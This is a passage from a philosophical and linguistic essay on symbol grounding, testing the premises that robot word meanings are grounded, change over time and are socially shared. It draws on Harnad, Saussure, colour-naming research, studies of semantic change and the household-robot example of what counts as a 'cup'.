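To recognise the animal as a horse, the creature needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever one might confuse with them. Icons aren't enough, because there are endless icons of horses and they blend into icons of mules and donkeys. Harnad thought that people learn most of these filters, because evolution couldn't have anticipated every category they would need. He suggested that a neural network could learn them too, by receiving icons with feedback about their names and adjusting its connections until it named them correctly.

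Both kinds of representation connect to horses by ordinary cause and effect. Harnad did not think that either one yet *means* a horse. An icon means its object no more than the image in a camera does, and the name "horse" is so far only a label that the creature reliably produces when a horse is there. Meaning needs names that combine into statements. Suppose "horse" and "stripes" each have their own icons and filters. Then one can write:

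*"Zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"*

The word "zebra" gets its grounding from the words that define it. Harnad took the example from a Chinese dictionary, whose entry for "zebra" amounts to "striped horse". Someone who knew horses and stripes but had never seen a zebra could use this definition to recognise one at first sight. The same entry leads a learner without a first language only from one meaningless symbol to another. Harnad claimed that some set of symbols must rest directly on the senses, but he didn't insist that "horse" is one of them. He also allowed that experience could revise these symbols.

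Harnad proposed two tests of whether the interpretation of a system's symbols belongs to the system itself. The system must meet the definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. The second test rules out the boat-and-pier interpretation, because a robot that reaches for china when it processes "cup1" isn't referring to a boat. Harnad conceded that passing both tests wouldn't guarantee that a system had captured subjective meaning.

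Harnad and two colleagues later simulated the inheritance step with a neural network. *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a review of the first fifteen years of work on the problem by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, describes the simulation. The network had 49 input units that served as a simple retina, and a trainer taught it to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles and then to name them. Next, the network learned to combine those names with new words such as "symmetric", which linked the new words to shapes. The researchers called learning through the senses "sensorimotor toil" and learning from other words "symbolic theft".

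The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou went further and doubted that thinking needs arbitrary tokens. Symbolic theories assume that concepts are *amodal*, meaning they belong to no particular sense. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes his objection, the "transduction problem" of how perceptual experience could turn into such tokens. His alternative was *perceptual symbols*. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) summarises a version he wrote with Jesse Prinz, in which the brain forms representations while perceiving things and later reuses them as stand-ins. Thinking about a cup would then involve partly replaying the experience of seeing and holding one. These replays can combine into new ideas and statements, which critics had thought only amodal symbols could do.

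If Barsalou is right, there is no gap between thought and perception to bridge. Some evidence suggests that he is. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* cites findings that language about actions activates the motor cortex and that language about colour or movement activates visual areas. But it also notes the objection that much of this evidence is correlational, so the activity might accompany understanding without contributing to it.

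### Whose meaning did Shakey have?

Shakey, a mobile robot from the early 1970s, accepted typed commands. In an example from Steels, someone tells it to drive into the next room and up to a large pyramid in one corner. To obey, the robot had to look around, build a model of what it saw, parse the sentence, relate the words to the model, and then make and carry out a plan. It did this slowly, with very little computing power by 2008 standards.

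Steels calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier working on sensor data, for deciding whether an object fits the concept. The robot Shakey had such a method for its pyramid symbol, and could find the pyramid with nobody there to interpret the symbol. But Nils Nilsson and the other designers had worked out what would count as "big" and as a "pyramid", and had programmed the procedures that linked the words to the things. Steels concludes that the meaning came from people, and thinks this part of the criticism of AI was justified.

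Steels says the same about robots that learn from examples and counterexamples. Such a robot finds its own method for recognising a cup, but people still choose the examples and supply the word. He holds that a robot has its own grounded symbols only if it links symbols to the world by itself.

Someone has to read the shopping list each time it is used, but Shakey's procedures only had to be written once. Harnad's dictionary illustrates the need for a reader. Steels's demand concerns the author, and it is hard to apply consistently because a child also learns the word "cup" from other people, who supply examples and corrections. If a robot's meaning is borrowed because people supplied its examples, then so is the child's.

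Steels has a better way to distinguish the child from Shakey. He thinks something is meaningful to an agent if it matters to what the agent is doing, as a mushroom's colour matters to someone avoiding poisonous ones. The child wants a drink, but Shakey wanted nothing from pyramids. Shakey may well have lacked a purpose of this kind, but a robot could have a good connection to pyramids without one.

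### Taddeo and Floridi's condition

Taddeo and Floridi turned the worry about where meaning comes from into a rule called the *zero semantical commitment condition*. A machine may not start with any meanings built in, and it may not receive any from someone who already has them. It may have sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as none of these has meanings built in. The machine has to develop all its meanings by interacting with its environment and with other machines.

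They checked eight proposed solutions and found that none met this condition. For Harnad's proposal, they imagined a robot with a camera and neural networks and asked where its category "quadruped animal" would come from. If people train the network on chosen examples, those people have supplied the category. If the network looks for patterns by itself, people still have to build in the biases that steer it and check whether the patterns make sense. In the simulation with squares and circles, the trainer told the network which categories were correct.

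The other proposals failed in similar ways. Ron Sun's system CLARION learned by reward and punishment, but the programmer had set the goals and the rewards. Sun suggested that evolution might produce the missing ability. Taddeo and Floridi replied that in artificial evolution the programmer writes the formula that determines which agents survive. In another experiment, eight simulated robots learned a vocabulary by imitating a ninth, which already knew all of it. Kismet, a sociable mechanical head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could learn to ask for a green object by saying "green". Taddeo and Floridi argued that Kismet used the word as a proper name for that one object, much as "Blackie" might name a black dog.

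Their strictest judgment was of a robot that recorded its distance from objects over time and grouped the resulting curves. Without a teacher or labels, it produced groups that matched events such as chasing, contact and escape. They still objected that the programmer had imposed the coordinate system on which the robot plotted its data.

If plotting distance against time counts as imported meaning, it's hard to see what could be built into a learning machine without breaking the rule. Human infants have a great deal built in too, and Taddeo and Floridi accept that children have an innate disposition to acquire language and a community of speakers to learn from. They don't allow a machine the same advantages because they want to know how meaning could begin in a machine. That is a legitimate question, but the first premise only concerns what a symbol needs in order to mean something. A robot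 that learned "cup" from the family would break the rule but could still fetch the right cup. Taddeo and Floridi themselves say the strategies they rejected may work in real machines.

Three years later, Steels declared the problem solved because his group's robots had invented their own words for colours. The rule would probably exclude this solution too, since Taddeo and Floridi had already rejected a similar guessing game between robots. Cangelosi (2011), in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, took a position in between. He divided the problem into linking symbols to things, linking symbols to one another, and agreeing on a shared set. He saw much progress on the first and third parts, but thought researchers had hardly begun to explain how a machine could link symbols to one another by itself. In Harnad's scheme, that is the step from "horse" and "stripes"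 to "zebra".

### Words that perception cannot ground

Even Steels, who thinks the symbol grounding problem has been solved, says that perception will never ground words like "serendipity" and "holy water". Holy water looks and tastes like other water, but is holy because a priest has blessed it. Serendipity is finding something good while looking for something else, and it has no characteristic appearance. Both terms are meaningful, so the premise is false if it requires a perceptual method for every symbol.

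Harnad's idea of inheritance partly solves the problem. "Holy water" can be defined in terms of water, a priest and a blessing, each of which connects with things that people see and hear. But this definition doesn't let anyone pick the right bottle from two on a shelf, whereas the definition of a zebra lets a person recognise one. Words like this can inherit a connection to the world without giving people the ability to identify their objects, which Harnad's second test requires.

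Numbers are even harder to ground. Most people can see at a glance that there are three cups on a table, but nobody can see at a glance that there are 4,312. People know what that number means because they can count and do arithmetic. Logical words don't refer to objects, so a filter has nothing to detect. Harnad's own definition of "zebra" contains an "and". He noted in passing that his system would need some logical words, such as "not", "and" and "all", but he didn't explain how they would be grounded. Cangelosi lists number words, function words such as "if" and "the", and abstract ideas such as beauty and time among the open challenges.

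Words like these are counterexamples to the idea that every symbol needs its own sensory connection, but not to Harnad's view, which requires direct grounding only for some symbols.

### Colour words and people born blind

Most speakers can connect colour words to what they see, but people blind from birth cannot. According to the US National Eye Institute (2021), the belief that such people can never truly understand colour goes back to the philosopher John Locke. On this view, they might learn that marigolds are "yellow", but only as an isolated fact.

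In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) asked three groups of 16 college students to judge how similar pairs of colour names were. One group had been totally blind from birth, another had lost their sight completely at about 15, and the third had normal vision. She then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, to turn their judgements into a map with similar names close together. For all three groups, including the students who had never seen a colour, the names formed much the same circle, running roughly from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet.

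People could learn from conversation that orange is close to red, so the map might reflect remembered remarks. A team at Johns Hopkins University tried to rule this out by asking about things nobody had heard of. According to Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, the researchers described objects from a remote island with its own language, tools and customs. One was a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and another was a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. Participants judged how likely it was that another object of the same kind would have the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave the same judgements, which they could not have memorised. Barratt, in a digest for the British Psychological Society, thinks the knowledge almost certainly came from language.

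Other studies have found differences. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 people born blind and 15 sighted people rated sentences that compared the redness of two objects. Both groups found "redder" most natural for two red things, less natural for red and purple, and least natural for red and blue, but the similarity of the colours affected the sighted group's ratings more. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants in an earlier study could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when sorting the items into groups. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites research in which blind adults' neural responses to words like "rainbow" differed from their responses to abstract words like "freedom" and to words for things they can perceive, like "rain".

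The studies show that a person can understand a colour word quite well without ever having seen the colour. Such a person still can't look at two cups and pick the red one. A definition of holy water also fails to provide this ability to pick out what a word refers to, and on Harnad's second test its absence would count as a gap in grounding. But unlike the learner with only a Chinese dictionary, the blind participants have held warm cups and eaten tomatoes, and they learned "red" from people with whom they already shared a world. The studies therefore support a modest version of the premise, in which a vocabulary as a whole needs contact with the world but many of its words can do without contact of their own.

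### Meaning from inference and reference from history

Two philosophical theories explain meaning without Harnad's icons and filters. One, *inferential role* theory, which Wilfrid Sellars and later Robert Brandom developed, holds that a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. This works very well for "and". Anyone who will infer "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and cold", and the reverse, knows what "and" means without having to connect the word to anything in the world. The theory also works well for numbers and for much of what blind people know about colour.

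If only inferences from words to other words count, the dictionary learner's problem returns for words like "cup", because a system of inferences that fits cups on tables also fits boats at piers. Sellars avoided this by including moves into and out of language, such as seeing a cup and saying "that's a cup", or hearing "pass the cup" and passing it. A theory that includes these moves includes grounding, even if it doesn't use the term, though it doesn't require any such move for "and". On this account, the robot's token Cup means more the more closely the robot's use of it matches the family's, including what the robot does with its hands.

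*Causal-historical* theories are about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. On Saul Kripke's version, somebody first applies a name to a thing, other people learn the name from them, and the word keeps referring to that thing. Later speakers needn't have met the thing or be able to recognise it. Harnad borrowed one of Kripke's examples, in which people first use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and later discover fool's gold. Being shiny and yellow turns out not to be enough to identify gold, but the word still refers to gold.

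If this is right, many words still need a connection to the world, but that connection can come from a community's history rather than from each speaker's senses. A person born blind refers to red by using the word that other English speakers use. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that ordinary speakers rely on experts to fix what their words refer to.

The theory also makes Shakey's dependence on its designers seem less of a problem, because nearly everyone gets their words from other people. But Kripke required the person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and Searle would dispute that Shakey could intend anything. The theory also does little to explain words like "and" or "serendipity", because nobody could have pointed at what they mean and named it.

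Both theories reject the claim that each symbol needs its own sensory grounding, but neither fully justifies the designer's list. An inferential theorist would want the list to match how the family uses words, and a causal theorist would ask whether a token that a designer typed into a machine continues the history of the English word.

### Why the survey calls the problem ill-posed

The grounded claim owes a great deal to Harnad, but Taniguchi and colleagues called his symbol grounding problem "ill-posed". They argued that he had adopted the mistaken starting point of the physical symbol system hypothesis by beginning with computer symbols and asking how to attach meaning to them. They thought that for a robot that lives with people, one should begin with human symbols, because people communicate in those. They also objected that the problem deals mainly with the grounded claim and leaves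 out the dynamic and social ones almost entirely.

Taniguchi and colleagues were right that Harnad began with computer symbols, since he said he would consider only the formal sense of "symbol". But his problem covers only one of the three premises, which makes it incomplete rather than ill-posed. His answer starts with sensory icons and builds names on top of them, rather than starting from ready-made tokens. He wrote that the only route from the senses to symbols runs "from the ground up". The robots that Taniguchi and colleagues wanted to build would form categories from sight, touch and sound in much the same way.

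The criticism has more force against Harnad's second test, which requires a robot to identify correctly everything its symbols refer to. His neural network learns from feedback about names. We can assume that everyone who gives feedback about horses will agree. But if the household robot holds up a bowl of tea, the grandfather will tell it the bowl is a cup, and the others will tell it the bowl isn't.

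## Second premise: shared symbols change and no one can fix them from above

Taniguchi and colleagues labelled their second premise "dynamic", although they worded it only as a denial that an authority could lay down one true symbol system. The label and the wording together contain three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The *plurality claim* is that many symbol systems would work, so none is the true one. The *change claim* is that a community's symbols shift over time. The *control claim* is that no person or organisation decides what those symbols mean.

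Traffic lights fit only the plurality claim. Another colour could have meant "go" (some early railways used white), but governments settled on green, and drivers have read it that way for generations. Playground slang, by contrast, changes every few years, and nobody controls it. Taniguchi and colleagues wrote that Saussure's principle of arbitrariness, which holds that no meaning requires a particular form, "embodies" the whole premise. The principle directly supports plurality, but connecting it to change and control takes further argument.

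### Where languages divide the colours

Taniguchi and colleagues applied arbitrariness both to labels and to the categories they name. Saussure's best-known example, that French speakers call an ox *boeuf* and German speakers call it *Ochs*, tests only labels, because he assumed that both words have the same meaning. The linguist Roman Jakobson noticed this slip, according to *Lost and not found* (2017), an essay on how later generations read Saussure. Colour words are a better test of categories, because colour is continuous and each language has to draw boundaries somewhere.

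Languages draw the boundaries between colors in different places. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* notes that English has one main word for blue, while Italian divides the same region between *azzurro* and *blu*. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives examples that differ more from English. Zuni has no term for orange, and its word for yellow also covers orange things. In Berinmo, one word covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another covers yellow, orange and part of green. A Zuni speaker can still describe an orange, much as an English speaker can describe a pale blue shirt without a word like *azzurro*. Each of these systems works, as the plurality claim requires.

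The largest collection of evidence is the World Color Survey, which researchers carried out between 1976 and 1980. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes how they interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages in small, non-industrialised societies, on average 24 people for each language. Each person gave the basic colour word for each of 330 coloured chips, shown in a fixed random order. The chips covered forty hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral shades from black to white.

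The results follow a pattern. In an earlier study of twenty languages, published in 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages draw colour boundaries in roughly the same areas and differ mainly in how many they draw. They also claimed that all basic colour terms come from a stock of eleven categories, which languages add in a fairly regular order. Researchers have since weakened some of these claims and now defend the regularities as statistical tendencies. The review *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* lists three distinctions that are close to universal: black against white, warm colours against cool ones, and red. The pattern may come partly from the eye. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* connects the two-way split of colours with the signals of the cone cells in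 the retina.

Efficiency may also play a part. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, simple programs that learned by reward divided colours in ways that were close to the best possible for communication. A designer could argue that if some ways of dividing colours are measurably better than others, we should calculate the best one and install it.

The best division of colours into three categories differs from the best division into eleven, and the number of colour words people want depends on how they live and whom they talk to. For example, researchers have recorded the colour words of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana, twice. According to *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025), hue played no primary part in the 1978 system but had become a main way of telling colour words apart by 2018, probably because speakers were in contact with English and with Twi,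 another Ghanaian language. They seem to have taken *mbruku* from English "blue", and they made a word for yellow-orange from their word for chicken fat. The new system draws finer distinctions, but it would be odd to say that the speakers of 1978 were wrong about colour.

Some scientists think that strong sunlight discolours the lens of the eye and makes blue and green harder to tell apart, so one could object that the speakers' eyes had changed. *Sunlight exposure cannot explain “grue” languages* answers this objection using Nafaanra and Japanese. Old Japanese used *ao* for both green and blue, and *midori*, the present word for green, came into use some time after 750. The authors know of no evidence that Ghana or Japan became markedly less sunny in the relevant period.

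A community can also get by with hardly any shared system for colour. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. The Hadza had no name for many of the coloured tiles they were shown, and they agreed little about most of the others. Yet the way individuals used their terms showed an early form of the categories common in other languages. People everywhere seem to lean towards similar categories, but this doesn't by itself produce a shared vocabulary.

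The plurality claim holds, but in a narrower form than Saussure's successors gave it. Human eyes and the need to communicate rule out many ways of naming colours, and a designer who ignored those limits would produce a bad list of colour terms. More than a hundred recorded systems still fit within them.

### Sounds that suit their meanings

Labels are not wholly arbitrary either. When asked which of two shapes, a rounded blob and a spiky star, is "bouba" and which is "kiki", most people call the blob "bouba". Neither word belongs to their language, so they can't be remembering a convention. The usual objection is that they are matching the shapes of the letters, because *b* and *o* are round and *k* is spiky.

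Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, tested this with 917 speakers of 25 languages, spanning nine language families and ten writing systems. Participants heard a recording of one word and picked the shape they thought fitted it, then did the same for the other word. The researchers counted a person as showing the effect only if both answers matched the expected shapes. They estimated that 72 per cent of people did so, compared with a cautious baseline of 50 per cent. Someone guessing independently each time would get both right only a quarter of the time.

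The effect was reliably above the baseline in 17 of the 25 languages. All 21 Swedish speakers made both matches, but only 36 per cent of Romanian speakers and under half of Mandarin and Turkish speakers did. The estimates for these last three languages were too uncertain to rule out chance. Speakers of languages with the Roman alphabet showed the effect somewhat more often than others, 75 per cent against 63 per cent, so spelling may help a little. A separate test found no reliable link between the answers and how round or spiky the two words look in each of the other scripts. Most participants also knew some English, but earlier studies had found the effect among Himba speakers in Namibia who could not read, and among people blind from early life who touched the shapes.

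*Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma* traces the association to physical properties of round and spiky objects, which would explain why people who share no language share the intuition. The association also seems to affect real vocabularies somewhat. Ćwiek and colleagues cite a finding that English nouns for round things, such as *balloon* and *hoop*, tend to have rounded vowels and sounds made with the lips, while nouns for spiky things, such as *cactus* and *fork*, more often have a hard *k*.

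In *The influence of iconicity and autistic traits on novel word learning*, people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States learned made-up words and then tried to recognise them. They did better when sound and shape matched, but the difference was small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. A tendency of that size can influence a vocabulary over many generations, but it leaves the choice between *tree*, *Baum* and the Chinese *shu* arbitrary.

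### Categories that a robot finds for itself

The 2015 survey's main evidence against complete arbitrariness is the robot that sorted household objects into categories close to human ones. It turned each object in front of a camera, squeezed it several times, and shook it near a microphone. The researchers then used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that other scientists had developed to sort documents into topics by the words they contain. They treated each object as a document and features of its look, feel and sound as words. The method grouped the objects without any labels from people. In a later version, the robot also estimated the number of categories itself.

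Taniguchi and colleagues attributed the resemblance to human categories to structure already present in the sensory data, and added that Saussure had admitted that symbols are "not completely arbitrary". But when Saussure uses nearly the same words in his chapter on change, he means that a language is a system with some logic to it. For example, anyone who knows the French words for twenty and two can work out *vingt-deux*. That logic relates words to other words, so it doesn't support the idea that the world is already divided into categories that words then follow.

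The robot result is also easier to get with household objects than with most things, because manufacturers design bottles to look and feel like what buyers already call bottles. A robot that sorts kitchen objects by shape and feel may partly be recovering distinctions that people built into them. Colours, weather or family relationships would be a harder test.

Even so, this concession limits what the premise can show. If the senses alone give us something close to the category of cups, a designer's list needn't be far wrong, and a robot can learn much of the category without hearing the word. But neither the designer nor the robot can learn from handling the objects whether a particular family counts a steel flask as a cup.

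### Why nobody can choose a new word

Saussure discussed change and control in a single chapter, beginning with why languages stay the same. A community seems to have chosen its words freely, since any sound would have done, but its members must use the signs already chosen. He compared this to choosing from a stacked deck. "No individual, even if he willed it", could alter the choice, and even the whole community "cannot control so much as a single word".

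The first of his four main reasons is that signs are arbitrary. People can argue about whether monogamy is more reasonable than polygamy because each has reasons in its favor, but there are no such reasons to prefer *soeur* to *sister*, so no reform gets started.

Saussure also argued that a language has too many signs to replace, whereas an alphabet has only twenty to forty letters and can be replaced. A language is also a complicated system that its daily users don't understand, so only specialists could plan a change, and he said that all such meddling had failed. His most important reason was that everybody uses language all the time. Nautical signals and religious rites involve a limited number of people for a limited time, so they are easier to revise. A language belongs to the whole of society, which he regarded as inert by nature.

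Saussure's argument from arbitrariness is weaker than it looks. It shows that nothing about sisters gives people a reason to prefer one word for them over another, but people have other reasons to change their words. They drop a word because it has become an insult, or adopt one because their neighbours use it, as Nafaanra speakers probably did with "blue". His better argument is that everyone's habits make a language hard to change, and this doesn't depend on arbitrariness.

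### Why words change anyway

Saussure argued that nobody can change a language, but also that every language changes. His main example is the Latin verb *necare*, "to kill", which became the French *noyer*, "to drown". In the Vulgar Latin of the fourth or fifth century, the word already meant "to drown" but still had much the same form. Its sounds changed later. Saussure didn't want to treat the change in meaning and the change in sound as different kinds of change, because each shifted the relationship between sound and meaning.

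He applied the same description to changes that do not affect meaning. Old German *dritteil* was transparently a "third part", since *Teil* means "part". Modern German *Drittel* still means one-third but no longer suggests a part. In English, the vowel in an old plural of *foot* changed, eventually giving *feet*, and speakers now use the vowel to distinguish singular from plural.

Saussure again explains this by arbitrariness. Practical purposes limit most human institutions, and even fashion can't stray far from the shape of the human body. No such constraint ties *necare* to killing, so nothing in the meaning stops the word from drifting. A pair of scales, his example of a symbol for justice, has a natural tie to its meaning that would resist this sort of drift.

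His editors added a footnote explaining that the two halves of the chapter are consistent, because a language changes even though its speakers cannot deliberately change it. *Lost and not found* treats the two principles as two points of view. An outside observer sees constant change, but to its speakers a language always seems settled. Someone who had lived for two thousand years in the right part of Europe might believe he still spoke the language of Cicero when he was in fact speaking French. The essay also suggests that speakers change words without meaning to. The first people who spoke of "adopting" an idea, on the model of adopting a child, were only trying to say something, but they slightly changed the word for everyone else.

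Saussure admitted that he had been less explicit about why languages must change than about why they resist change, and he fell back on the remark that time changes everything. His clearest contribution is the claim that change needs both time and a community of speakers. He thought we would probably see no change in the language of one person who lived alone for several centuries, and we would see none in a community's language if we left out time. The household robot with its list is like the person living alone, because its entry for "cup" stays the same when no other speaker ever affects it.

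### Esperanto

Saussure applied his principle even to invented languages such as Esperanto, which Ludwik Zamenhof published in 1887. He said that the creator of a language controls it only until other people start using it, and he compared anyone who proposed a fixed language for posterity to a hen that has hatched a duck's egg. If Esperanto succeeded, he said, it would probably pass from one generation to the next by laws that had nothing to do with its logical design, and there would be "no turning backwards".

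Esperanto's later history supports him only in part. Its speakers have changed the vocabulary, coining words for things that Zamenhof never saw, and many now prefer *kemio* to the older *ĥemio* for chemistry and *Francio* to *Francujo* for France. But the core of the language has hardly changed. At their first world congress, in 1905, Esperantists accepted a basic grammar and word list as binding on everyone. When reformers proposed improvements two years later, most speakers rejected them, and the reformers left with their own language, Ido.

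Zamenhof did lose control of Esperanto, but the people who took over kept the language as it was. They could do this because they were few and committed, and most had chosen to learn it as adults. Saussure's prediction was about an Esperanto that had become everybody's property, which has never happened.

### How fast words change

Saussure thought that some change was inevitable but did not say how fast it happens. Later researchers have tried to measure the rate, and the best-known results link it to how often people use a word.

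Some words last for thousands of years, while others are replaced. In a recording for The Open University, people count in several related languages, and the words for two (Italian *due*, Spanish *dos*, Dutch *twee* and German *zwei*) all come from the same old word. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel contrasts these with the words for bird, which are *uccello* in Italian, *pájaro* in Spanish, *Vogel* in German and *avis* in Latin. He and Quentin Atkinson estimated a half-life for words, the time after which a word has an even chance of having been replaced. In 2007 they and a colleague reported on 200 basic meanings in 87 Indo-European languages. Frequently used words had changed more slowly, and frequency of use accounted for about half of the variation in replacement rates.

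English verbs follow a similar pattern. An abstract quoted in Discover's *evolution of language* traces a set of irregular verbs: 145 of them were still irregular in Middle English, and 98 are today. An irregular verb's half-life is proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a verb that people use a hundred times less often becomes regular ten times as fast.

*The role of frequency of use in lexical change* casts doubt on how general the pattern is. It compared 1,147 pairs of related words in Classical Latin and modern Spanish, and 1,231 in Classical and modern Greek, scoring each pair on a six-point scale from regular sound change to replacement by a foreign word. Frequent words had changed less in both languages, but the link was weak and came mostly from borrowed words, which tend to be rare. The study measured change within a single language's history, not replacement across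 a language family, so the result doesn't overturn the 2007 finding, though it makes frequency look less like a general law of language.

A word can also keep its form while its meaning changes. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, measured this change in six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese, the longest covering two centuries. For each decade, they represented every word as a *vector*, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They then aligned the vectors of successive decades and measured how much a word had changed by the distance between its old and new vectors.

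Their method recovers shifts that historians of English know well. *Broadcast* moves away from scattering seed and towards radio from about 1920, and *awful* moves from "majestic" to "disgusting". In French, *asile* drifts from hospitals towards asylum seekers. The Chinese word for virus moves closer to the word for computer in the second half of the twentieth century. Of the ten English words that their best method ranked as having changed most since the 1900s, seven had really shifted, compared with one of ten for their crudest method.

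From these distances they proposed two laws. Frequent words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster than equally frequent words with few. In their formula, the rate of change is proportional to frequency raised to a power between -1.24 and -0.30, depending on the language and the collection, and to a measure of the number of senses raised to a power between 0.08 and 0.53. (They rescaled the change scores before fitting the formula, so these exponents can't be read as saying that a word is so many times slower than another.)

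A year later, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested the laws by shuffling passages of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 between decades. Each "decade" then held a mixture of the whole century, so no meaning could have changed from one to the next. Yet the correlation between word frequency and apparent change was -0.747 in the shuffled texts, almost the same as the -0.748 in the real ones. The frequency law was mostly a product of the measuring method, which gives unsteady vectors to rare words. The effect of having many senses was also largely a product of the method. They allowed that a real but much smaller effect might remain, and a review, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), treated the existence of such laws as an open question.

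The claim that words change doesn't depend on the laws about which ones do. The test that Dubossarsky and colleagues used to reject those laws is also good evidence for the claim, because words moved further in the real texts than in the shuffled ones.

These rates are of limited use to a robot's designer because they describe national languages, and usage within a household can change much faster. The family's "cup" shifted in the week that the daughter got her flask. If only national languages changed, with half-lives measured in centuries, a careful dictionary would be good enough for a robot that will last ten years. To decide how often the list needs updating, the designer would have to know how fast usage changes within a household, but nobody has a corpus of what one household says.

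### Meanings set by a committee

The control claim has clear counterexamples, of which the metre is probably the best. French scientists defined it in the 1790s as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, then made a metal bar to represent it. Since 1875 an international treaty has put the unit in the care of member states, whose delegates meet in the General Conference on Weights and Measures. The Conference redefined the metre in 1960 using the wavelength of light from krypton, and in 1983 as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. Shopkeepers use the Conference's metre every day, even if they have never heard of the Conference.

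The Latin verb *necare* drifted in use, and lexicographers had to update their dictionaries. The reverse happens with the metre, whose definition the delegates rewrite with great care so that its length stays the same for all practical purposes.

Chemists also have an authority, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which approves the names of new elements and publishes rules that give almost any compound a systematic name. The system has roots in the 1780s, when Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues replaced a jumble of traditional names with ones based on what substances contain. Even here, established usage influences names. Lavoisier chose the name "oxygen", meaning "acid-former", because he believed that all acids contain the element. He was wrong, but the name stayed. The Union's rules give water the systematic name *oxidane* but also accept "water".

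The vote on "planet" was the most public of these decisions. In August 2006, a few hundred members of the International Astronomical Union, meeting in Prague, voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto failed the last condition and became a dwarf planet. Textbooks adopted the definition within a year or two, but many members of the public did not. In 2007 the lawmakers of New Mexico, where the discoverer of Pluto had long worked, declared it a planet whenever it passes through their skies. Speakers also soon made a new word from the decision, "plutoed", meaning demoted, which the American Dialect Society chose as its word of the year.

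In all three cases, the authority serves a fairly small group of experts who care more about sharing a single meaning than about getting the one they prefer. Each authority also has some means of getting compliance. The metre is backed by inspectors and trade law, chemical names by journal editors and product labels, and "planet" by little beyond textbooks and professional habit. Each also has a recognised procedure for revising its decisions. Saussure had most of this in mind when he distinguished nautical signals from language on the ground that only a limited number of people use them, but he overlooked how far such a vocabulary can spread once a government backs it.

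Governments have sometimes intervened in everyday language as well. Turkey replaced its Arabic-based script with Latin letters in 1928, which fits Saussure's remark about alphabets, and in the following decade began a campaign to replace Arabic and Persian words with Turkish ones. The campaign succeeded with some words, although Saussure said such meddling always fails. *Okul* replaced *mektep* as the ordinary word for a school, but the Arabic loan *kitap* is still the word for a book. Even with the support of schools, newspapers and a determined president, the campaign could change only the words that speakers were willing to change.

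The control claim is therefore false if it means that no one can ever set the meaning of a shared symbol. It does hold for most kitchen words, because no organisation has the authority or the means to enforce their meanings. These cases do not weaken the plurality claim, since the delegates who fixed the metre were choosing a useful length and had no true one to discover. Symbols also still change, though an authority can slow the change, schedule it, or confine it to the details of a definition.

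An authority can fix some meanings of "cup" but not others. US regulators define a cup as 240 millilitres for nutrition labels, and a robot measuring flour from an American packet should use that figure, whatever the family means by the word. But that definition doesn't help the robot work out what the daughter means when she asks for her cup.

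## Third premise: what a person has in mind differs from what the community shares

When the grandfather in the household calls his tea bowl a cup, he seems to have something different in mind from the rest of the family. The third premise, the social claim, generalises this to individuals and their communities. But what an individual has in mind could differ in three ways from what the community shares, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

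What a person has in mind and what the community shares might differ in *format*. A grandfather's knowledge of cups may be a blurred memory of shapes, weights and warmth, while the word "cup" is a distinct item that he either says or doesn't say. They might differ in *content*, because bowls count as cups for him but not for his granddaughter. They might also differ in *location*, if the family's meaning of "cup" is spread across its members rather than held in any one person's head. If everyone in the family had exactly the same blurred memories, the private and shared meanings would differ in format but not in content. Two dictionaries with different definitions of "cup" differ in content but have the same format.

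What a person has in mind can differ in content, location or format from what the community shares. Taniguchi and colleagues describe all three differences without separating them. In 2015 they said that internal representations first form through a body's own contact with its surroundings. They started from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of the *umwelt*, the subjective world that an animal's senses and movements give it. A robot and a person begin with very different worlds, and two people with slightly different ones, so their representations should differ in content. Taniguchi and colleagues also described human symbol systems as something a society retains, which concerns location. In 2018 they objected that classical AI confuses words with tokens in the mind, an objection mostly about format.

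### Blurred categories and separate words

There is good evidence that people's categories have blurred edges. In a well-known study from the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked them to name each one. As the vessels got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", with no sharp line between them. People were also more likely to say "bowl" if he asked them to imagine the vessel full of mashed potato.

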